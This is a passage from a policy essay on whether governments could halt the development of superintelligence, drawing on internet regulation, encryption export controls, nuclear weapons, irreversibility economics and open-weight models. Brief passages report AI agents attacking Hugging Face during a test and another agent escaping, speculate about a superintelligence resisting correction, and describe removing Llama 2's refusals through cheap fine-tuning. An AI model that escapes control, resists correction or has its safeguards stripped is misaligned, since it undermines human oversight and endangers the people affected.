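John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), he told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He was protesting against the Telecommunications Act, signed by President Clinton that day, which restricted indecent material online. In his covering message, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that a single swear word on the internet could now cost someone $250,000.

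Four years later Clinton himself was nearly as confident. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) compared China's attempts to crack down on the internet to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall" and wished it good luck. He was asking Congress to normalise trade with China, and he predicted that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", whether anyone liked it or not.

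China let the internet in and filtered it. Traffic to and from other countries passes through a few gateways run by state-controlled carriers. Equipment there blocks listed sites, returns false results when a computer looks up a banned site's address, and cuts connections that contain forbidden words. Inside the country, the government makes companies register users and censor their posts.

People can often get past the filter with a virtual private network, which hides where a connection is going, but few try. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet, and reported in 2019 that nearly half never activated them. Hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to. Alibaba and Tencent became enormous companies behind the filter, but the political change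 that Clinton thought would come with innovation did not happen.

In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained how governments regained control. Internet users are physically in some country, and so are the companies that connect them, host their pages and handle their money. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep people in France away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its visitors were. Experts told the court that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French visitors from their network addresses, and the court threatened a fine of 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could seize, banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001.

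Governments could reach foreign sellers through payment systems even when the sellers had no local office. In 2002 New York's attorney general got Citibank to stop processing its cardholders' payments to gambling sites, many of which were abroad.

Barlow had nearly conceded the point in the declaration itself, where he called people's "virtual selves" immune to governments "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending foreign websites an e-mail that the authorities had sent to the press. Yahoo had given the police information that helped identify him. When Clinton spoke at an internet conference in Hangzhou that year, he disappointed campaigners who had asked him to defend Shi publicly, according to The New York Sun's *Clinton Goes to China*.

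Some governments switch the internet off. Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026) counts a record 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* counts far fewer, 916 over seven years, and finds that about 71% of them lasted a day or less. Governments usually restore the connection quickly, probably because businesses and the governments themselves need it.

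### The encryption dispute

Barlow's prediction held up much better for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program that let anyone encrypt e-mail on a home computer. Copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years as a possible arms exporter and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the government would have found much harder to ban. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

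The Clinton administration had offered a compromise in 1993, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and could combine the halves when the police had legal authority to listen. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could make the chip encrypt a call without giving the police a usable key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, because people could already get encryption for which no agency held a key.

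Export rules kept products weak for longer, because companies could usually export only encryption with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare computing time to try them, and in eight days he read a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser. The American version had 128-bit keys, with 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, so at the same speed he would have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ years.

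American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to competitors because of the rules, and some judges held that source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever the length of the key, after a single review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that encryption then became the basis of online shopping and banking.

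The controls on PGP failed because it was a small, finished program. Anyone with a copy could run it on an ordinary computer without a server, an account or a payment, and needed nothing more from Zimmermann. Mathematicians abroad could also have written something similar, and PGP's main cipher came from Switzerland. An auction site, by contrast, needs staff, buildings and a bank to keep operating, so a court can make demands of it for as long as it runs. File sharing followed the same pattern. Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* reports that the music and film industries were able to get Napster and Megaupload shut down, but that BitTorrent, a method that users' computers follow without any central company, survived.

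Governments have regained some control even over encryption by pressuring companies. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for cloud backups, after reports that the British government had demanded access to them. A determined person in Britain can still encrypt a file with PGP, but most people use whatever encryption their phone provides.

### Which parts of AI are like the internet

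| What a government tries to control | On the internet | Result | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published code** | PGP | Failed within ten years | Models that anyone can download |
| **A company's service** | Yahoo's auctions | Worked | Models that run on a company's own servers |
| **Physical equipment** | China's gateways, shutdowns | Works, at a cost | Chips and large data centres |

AI use has spread as internet use did, but faster. Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Some companies also publish open weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter the trained model, and nobody can recall the copies. But superintelligence would start in the few large data centres where companies train frontier models, so people who want to prevent it need to control equipment and companies first, and code only later.

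Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, best defend the view that controls on AI would fail as controls on encryption did. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that the main techniques are well known, and that published models are only months behind the best private ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict published models, then customers' access to private ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They think it would end up with permanent power over what people may publish and study.

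Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools made software safer because defenders could get them as easily as attackers could and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, along with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

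Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that nobody can keep a capability scarce for long once several companies have it and some of them publish their models. But published models stay only months behind the best ones because a few companies keep advancing the frontier and others choose to publish. Both groups have offices, payrolls and electricity bills, so governments can enforce orders against them, as France did against Yahoo. A ban on training more powerful models would be an order to those companies, which is the kind of control that worked on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about liberty is a good reason to think hard before giving such an order, but it isn't evidence that the order would fail. Their best argument that it would fail is that a single breakthrough could make models much cheaper to train. If a home computer could train a dangerous model, controls on training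 would fail as the controls on PGP did.

### What governments did for the internet

Cruz credits the internet's success to a "light touch". In his account, Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and suspended internet taxes in 1998, and the United States made record gains in productivity and investment in the five years to 2000. Europe regulated heavily, and the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. He wants to do the same for AI, and his SANDBOX Act would let companies ask regulators to waive or change existing rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?* calls this "a proven approach". Altman made a similar argument at the hearing when he opposed mandatory testing of AI before release, according to the Tampa Free Press' *US Warned*.

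Cruz is right that light regulation was a deliberate policy. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary laws should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.

But Congress also gave internet companies a legal protection that other businesses lacked. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts because it moderated them. Section 230, part of the 1996 Act, reversed this. The law no longer treats an online service as the publisher of what its users write, even if the service removes some of it. A newspaper that prints a reader's libel has no such protection. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's main indecency rules in 1997 but left Section 230 standing.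 Barlow had called the Act an atrocity, but this part of it became one of the internet's main protections. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what a chatbot writes. If they are right, Congress would have to pass a new law to give AI companies the same protection.

Public money also helped build the internet. The Defense Department paid for its first network and for the rules that computers on the internet use to exchange data. The National Science Foundation ran the main American network for universities until 1995 and helped fund the laboratory that wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser. Regulators had already required AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on telephones, to let customers connect other companies' equipment, including modems, to its lines. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked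 for continued investment in the National Science Foundation. That is closer to what the government did for the internet than leaving AI alone would be.

The comparison with Europe is also weak. Cruz says that Europe required "prior approval", but the European Union's main law on online business, passed in 2000, barred member states from requiring such approval for online businesses. It also gave companies that host other people's content some protection from lawsuits. Cruz himself attributes part of the economic gap to shale oil and gas. Exchange rates and faster American population growth explain some of the rest. Light rules may still have helped American companies, but a huge domestic market and plentiful venture capital also helped.

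The internet's benefits are very large. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated in 2019 that the typical American user would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. Some of the harms took a long time to establish. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004 and then to one college after another. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to compare colleges that had Facebook with those that didn't yet, and found that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Cruz now wants to keep children under 13 off social media, and he co-wrote a law that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes.

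This history partly supports him. The lawmakers of 1996 worried about swear words and indecent pictures, and they could hardly have written sensible rules for social networks that didn't exist yet. Waiting let lawmakers learn which harms were real. But waiting works only when people can repair the damage afterwards, as they can by setting a minimum age for social media. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

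Cruz's account of European history also fits badly with his claim that AI is coming whether people like it or not. He says that Europe's approach "killed the tech industry" there. If so, governments can stop technology companies from growing. Cruz would answer that the industry grew in America instead. That is a fair point about a region that regulates alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that includes America.

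### Minitel and the internet that lost

Some kind of computer network was probably inevitable in rich countries. In the 1960s Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out packet switching, which cuts messages into small pieces, sends each piece separately and reassembles them on arrival. A French team under Louis Pouzin built an experimental network in the early 1970s.

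France also had a mass online service more than a decade before most people had heard of the web. From the early 1980s the state telephone company gave households a small terminal called Minitel, at first to replace the printed telephone directory. Minitel had about nine million terminals at its peak, and people used them to check bank accounts, book trains, shop and flirt with strangers. The telephone company put the charges on customers' bills and passed a share to whoever ran each service. Minitel, which closed in 2012, was safe, easy to use and profitable, but each new service needed the company's approval.

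The internet's technical rules, known as TCP/IP, also had a serious rival in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which international standards committees began to design in the late 1970s. European governments and large computer makers supported OSI, and from 1990 the American government required its agencies to buy equipment that could use it. But the committees were slow, while TCP/IP already worked and came free with a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used. The National Science Foundation had chosen TCP/IP for its network in 1985, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had beaten OSI.

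An internet built on OSI would still have carried e-mail and probably something like the web. But telephone companies had a lot of influence over OSI, and they might have kept more control over which services existed and what they cost, as they did with Minitel. The openness that Barlow and Clinton both thought made the internet ungovernable was partly the result of decisions by public officials.

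AI may be similar. Once computers were fast enough, someone was probably going to build programs that write and hold conversations, but whether companies publish their models, and whether they aim at superintelligence or narrower tools, could be as open as the choice between Minitel and TCP/IP was. The internet is poor evidence about whether governments could prevent superintelligence, because no major government tried to prevent computer networks. The Soviet Union came closest, though unintentionally. Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network for managing the economy, but in 1970 the leadership refused to fund most of it, partly because ministries were fighting over who would control it. Other countries built networks anyway, which supports the claim that no country can prevent a technology by abstaining alone, but not the claim that an agreement would fail.

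### AI as a normal technology

AI as Normal Technology, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best case for expecting AI to spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. They separate the invention of better models from three slower steps: turning models into useful products, people learning to use them, and organisations and laws adapting. They argue that most benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Governments would therefore have many chances to influence the result, however quickly the models improved.

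Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about how people use AI rather than how many have access to it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In the 1990s, expensive computers and slow telephone connections gave people years to get used to the internet. AI products reach everyone at once, so adoption feels much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think it is. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses another obstacle. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can correct it, and many people don't want to be the test subjects.

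Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism. They agree that AI isn't going away, but they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In their view, nobody will reach the kind of superintelligence that the racers imagine.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take decades to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis. The two surveys evidently differed in their questions and in the doctors they sampled, so neither settles how fast AI is spreading.

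The AI Futures Project's better point is that AI companies don't have to wait for anybody. They are skilled users of their own models, face little regulation and can use each new model to build the next. Engineers also used the internet to improve the internet, but they still had to do the engineering themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better-designed AI would still run into limits in the outside world. Their argument is plausible for medicine or robotics but less so for AI research, most of which happens on computers. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and Amodei says it has begun.

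AI systems can also act on their own, which the internet can't. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that slow effects wouldn't make AI a normal technology. TCP/IP carries whatever people send and has no aims. The nearest thing to an exception is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released one that spread much further than he intended. Unlike a worm, which follows the instructions its author wrote, an AI agent can look for a new method when the first one fails.

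OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before any customer had used them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that risks come from deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that letting the agents reach the outside world was a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have stopped them. They believe people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. But another OpenAI agent escaped in September, which suggests that control is harder than they think.

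## What makes a technology irreversible

The race argument's last premise is that once superintelligence exists, nobody can undo or contain it. People say much the same about the atomic bomb and the internet, but they may have any of four obstacles in mind: people remember that the technology is possible, they still have the skill and equipment to make it, copies have spread too widely for anyone to collect, or society depends on it so heavily that nobody is willing to give it up.

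| | Knowing it is possible | Skill and equipment | Copies | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Permanent | May decay over decades | Each needs its own uranium or plutonium | Low outside a few governments and their allies |
| **Internet** | Permanent | Everywhere | Billions of connected devices | Very high |
| **Published AI model** | Permanent | Widespread for running it, rare for training the best ones | Nobody can recall them | Low for any one model, because users can switch |
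| **Uncontrolled superintelligence** | Permanent | Partly in the system itself | The system might make its own | Hardly matters if people can't switch it off |

A technology is harder to give up when people depend on it in daily life. Governments could dismantle every nuclear warhead without disrupting households, but those that shut down the internet usually restore it within a day. Dependence on AI is growing too, with hundreds of millions of people using chatbots every week. But a ban on training more capable models could leave the existing ones running, so dependence is a better argument against withdrawing AI than against halting its development, although investors have also come to depend on the next model.

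### Uninventing the bomb

A group of prominent American defence scholars once compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this is at least partly wrong. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have not written down completely and perhaps can't. People don't learn to ride a bicycle from a book, for example. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, and if people stop practising, it can die out.

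MacKenzie and Spinardi think that if the world stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, engineers who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old drawings. Their evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the history of other countries' programmes.

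Physicists badly underestimated the work at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the laboratory because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had expected to buy a gun from the army or navy that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun would do, so they had to design one.

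Nuclear weapon designers in the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still didn't trust them. One said the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the bomb's actual yield was within 25% of it. They relied on judgement for the rest, and a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything designers knew into a secret textbook, but found the subject "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers.

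The most persuasive evidence is from countries that tried to copy a bomb that already worked:

- **The Soviet Union** had a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had helped design it. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments his team had to do.
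- **Britain** had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The project still took five years. The British couldn't stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.
- **Pakistan**, according to American officials, received a tested design from China and still needed several years to make the explosive system work. One official said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".
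- **Iraq** bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from abroad, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. It was short of skilled people, though it had also lost a reactor to Israeli bombing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi list several weaknesses in their case. Each of these countries had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Every foreign programme they studied seems to have succeeded in its first test, which is surprising if copying is so hard. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement, but the few who supported a ban agreed that judgement mattered.

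Engineers who wanted to bring the bomb back would also have advantages that the first designers lacked. They would know that it could work, which matters a great deal. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, and Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that they could build one too. They could learn some of the skills from nuclear power stations and makers of conventional explosives. They might also settle for a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with fissile material could build one from readily available equipment, though he later co-wrote a less alarming assessment.

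This evidence is much stronger on how hard it is to copy a bomb than on how skills decay, because no nuclear power has tried to restart after stopping for two generations. There are some signs of decay. When the United States paused testing between 1958 and 1961, designers grew more confident in their calculations, and a later test showed they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the agency responsible for America's warheads said that the laboratory staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". But the laboratories still vouch for the arsenal every year, even though the United States has not tested a bomb since 1992. They spend billions of dollars on computing and experiments to maintain these skills.

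Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse when a country dismantles the whole system behind its weapons, including the materials, institutions and tacit knowledge. The country could still rebuild the bomb, but it would take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, and think that other countries with good intelligence agencies might notice the effort before it succeeded.

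### Whether AI knowledge would decay

AI knowledge is less likely to decay in this way. Machinists still have to build a bomb from its design, whereas a model's code and weights are the product itself, and computers can copy them exactly. Someone who found today's best model on a disk in 2080 would need suitable hardware to run it, but wouldn't need its developers' skill.

Training a new frontier model takes more know-how. Researchers have to judge which small experiments will still work at a much larger scale, choose the data, and keep many thousands of chips working together for months. Published papers don't contain everything they know, which is one reason companies have offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. But rivals have picked up such skills quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and didn't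 publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it had made it. DeepSeek's staff were already experts working in the field, though, so we can't infer from their speed what beginners could do after a thirty-year halt.

Chipmaking is probably the skill most at risk of being lost. Factories for advanced chips depend on engineers with years of practice and on machines that only one company can build. If those factories closed for a generation, reopening them might take as long as rebuilding a weapons programme. But demand for fast chips in phones, cars and scientific computing would preserve the skill, as nuclear power preserves some of the skills needed to make a bomb.

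AI may also preserve the know-how that was supposed to fade during a halt. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That description fit programs that followed written rules, but neural networks learn from examples and can acquire skills that nobody has spelled out. If a model can do much of an AI researcher's work, anyone who keeps a copy preserves part of that researcher's skill. A treaty signed in 2027 therefore couldn't count on people forgetting how to build AI, and would have to rely on controlling chips and inspecting data centres.

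### Collingridge's dilemma

People usually learn what a technology does to society by using it. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma this creates. Early on, people could easily change a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). American lawmakers were at the early stage of this dilemma in 1996, when they worried about swear words online, eight years before Facebook.

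Collingridge thought societies could still keep some control over technology by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling think that later writers cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with his arguments. They note that he also advised societies to keep several technical options open, to limit how entrenched a technology becomes, and to be wary of relying on a few very large installations with specialised and expensive infrastructure.

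Frontier AI does badly by most of these standards. Companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into one family of methods and a small number of giant data centres. A halt would be easier to enforce because there are so few sites, but more expensive to order because so much money is invested in them. A model that runs only on its developer's servers does better, because the developer can withdraw it in minutes. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research also fits Collingridge's approach, because it gives staff time to find a serious fault before the model helps to build its successor.

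His remedy fails if the first serious mistake can't be corrected, as would be the case if people built a superintelligence and it escaped their control. They would have to learn enough before building it, from weaker systems or from theory, so it matters how much they could learn by waiting.

### What a year's delay is worth

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, originally to decide whether to develop wild land. A government that puts off flooding a valley can still flood it later, but can't get the valley back once it has. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that this asymmetry gives waiting an extra value. Economists now call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only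 if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is something to learn in the meantime.

Suppose that building superintelligence has an 80% chance of turning out well and a 20% chance of turning out badly. A good outcome is worth 10 if people build it now and 9 if they build it in a year. A bad outcome is worth -30. If people learn beforehand that it would turn out badly, they don't build it and get 0.

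| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2.0 |
| Wait, and learn which case holds | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 | 7.2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 | 1.2 |
| Build now, if people could withdraw a bad result at a loss of 2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 | 7.6 |

Waiting a year is far better than building now if people settle the question in that time, and worse if they learn nothing. If they could undo a bad result with little loss, they should build at once and find out.

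People would probably learn something in between from a year of research. Suppose they develop a test that detects a fraction q of the bad cases with no false alarms. Waiting is worth 1.2 + 6q, which is more than 2.0 if q is above about 13%. If the test also wrongly flags one good case in ten as bad, it has to detect about 25% of the bad ones. Even a poor test can therefore justify a year's delay when the loss is this large.

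Much of the dispute over pausing AI is about what would happen during that year. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. Some supporters of racing reject that assumption for AI, because they think people can learn to control more capable systems only by building them. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause would teach researchers little, but he now expects them to learn a great deal from extra time. In the example, this moves him from near the 1.2 towards the 7.2, even if his view of the danger hasn't changed.

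The example leaves out rivals. Suppose a rival might build superintelligence during the year, a bad outcome would be a loss of 30 for everyone, and a good one would be worth nothing to whoever had waited. Waiting beats building now only if the rival is less than about 39% likely to go ahead, even if the year would reveal everything. Someone who wouldn't wait alone could therefore still gain a lot from an agreement in which everybody waits.

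### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights are the clearest example of irreversible AI today, because people can run a published model on computers that its developer can't see or reach. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anybody install it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading.

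People can also remove a published model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model so that it rarely refused harmful requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a customer who tries something similar.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so this is also a rough guide to how far open models trail closed ones in late 2026. If the gap stays that wide, a closed model released in January will have an equivalent that anyone can download by about August.

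Governments can still do several things about a model they can't recall. Most people use large models through a company that hosts them, and that company has to obey the law. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies needs a great many chips, which governments can track or restrict. Defenders can also use closed models to find and fix weaknesses in software in the months before open models catch up. And a government can stop a company from publishing its next model.

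A published model also becomes less useful to attackers as defenders get better models. This helps a lot against hacking, because a flaw stays repaired on computers whose owners install the update. It helps less against biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would stay dangerous until vaccines or controls on the materials improved. Whether a company should publish a model therefore depends partly on how quickly people can build defences against its worst uses.

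### Discoveries that are ruinous by default

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. Bostrom imagines that it took only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists it dismissed would have guessed the reason. After the first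 cities were destroyed, the authorities might have tried to confiscate all glass and search people's homes.

In Bostrom's imagined history, making a bomb would take no tacit knowledge or rare material, so the obstacles that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe would disappear. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". This is a fair description of his imagined bomb, but it is more sweeping than MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence allows for the real one.

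His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

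Under the hypothesis, civilisation could still survive, because people could develop a defence or change the conditions that make the technology ruinous. But Bostrom thinks that constant surveillance of everyone in the world would be the only general protection against some discoveries, and that governments might need it in place beforehand. He also suggests milder measures against particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

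Many readers object that the surveillance could replace one possible irreversible disaster with another. A government that could watch everyone in real time could also find and crush its opponents, so if it became a tyranny, people might never be able to remove it. A reader commenting on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of some biological discovery could kill billions of people. The reader also quotes his view that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as that hypothesis is likely. The correction is fair, but the danger of tyranny remains for anyone who thinks the hypothesis is probably true.

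The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a ban on superintelligence depends on when the ban starts. As long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and the companies that own them. But if training became possible on home computers, as MIRI's team fears it would without limits on research, superintelligence would be much like Bostrom's easy bomb. That possibility is a serious objection to a permanent ban.

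### Governing what nobody can undo

A technology can be irreversible and still be governed. Scholars have compared the bomb to fire, which nobody can uninvent. But cities have building codes, arson laws and fire brigades, and far fewer of them burn down than in the seventeenth century. Nobody can make physicists forget fission either, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

A technology can also be easy to reverse and hardly governed. OpenAI or Anthropic could switch off a model on its own servers today, but the American government has so far asked the companies only for voluntary promises.

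Unlike fire or the bomb, an uncontrolled superintelligence could resist people's attempts to correct it. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a superintelligence that has escaped control, and by then no law would help. But this has no bearing on whether governments can stop people from building one, and it gives them a strong reason to try.

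## Other technologies that were held back

Governments and scientists have held back other technologies besides nuclear weapons. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made this a central part of her case for slowing AI. She names about ten valuable fields that she thinks people have slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics, including fracking, cloning and geoengineering. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

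She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even where nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

### What counts as a case

Grace's list is mostly educated guesses, but her colleagues have looked at a few cases more closely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three for the project:

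- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Scientists and campaigners prevented most of the research.
- **Nuclear power** met public opposition and costly safety rules in many countries. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023.
- **Challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow such trials, and the first for Covid came after regulators had approved several vaccines.

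These sums are large, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges it is unclear who could have collected them. Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, since demand wasn't changing that fast. A company that forgoes a technology like this loses far less than society does.

Some technologies that seem to have been held back are not clear examples of restraint. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors partly because growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. A technology can also seem to have been abandoned when work on it continues in secret. In 1985 a historian could easily have listed biological weapons as something the superpowers had given up, when the Soviet Union was making them by the tonne.

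But a search can also miss real cases, because a laboratory that quietly drops an idea rarely publishes the fact, and people later assume the idea would never have worked. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) notes that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. Like lists of inventions, his collection can't show what share of possible technologies people refuse, but individual cases can help show what made restraint possible.

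### Recombinant DNA

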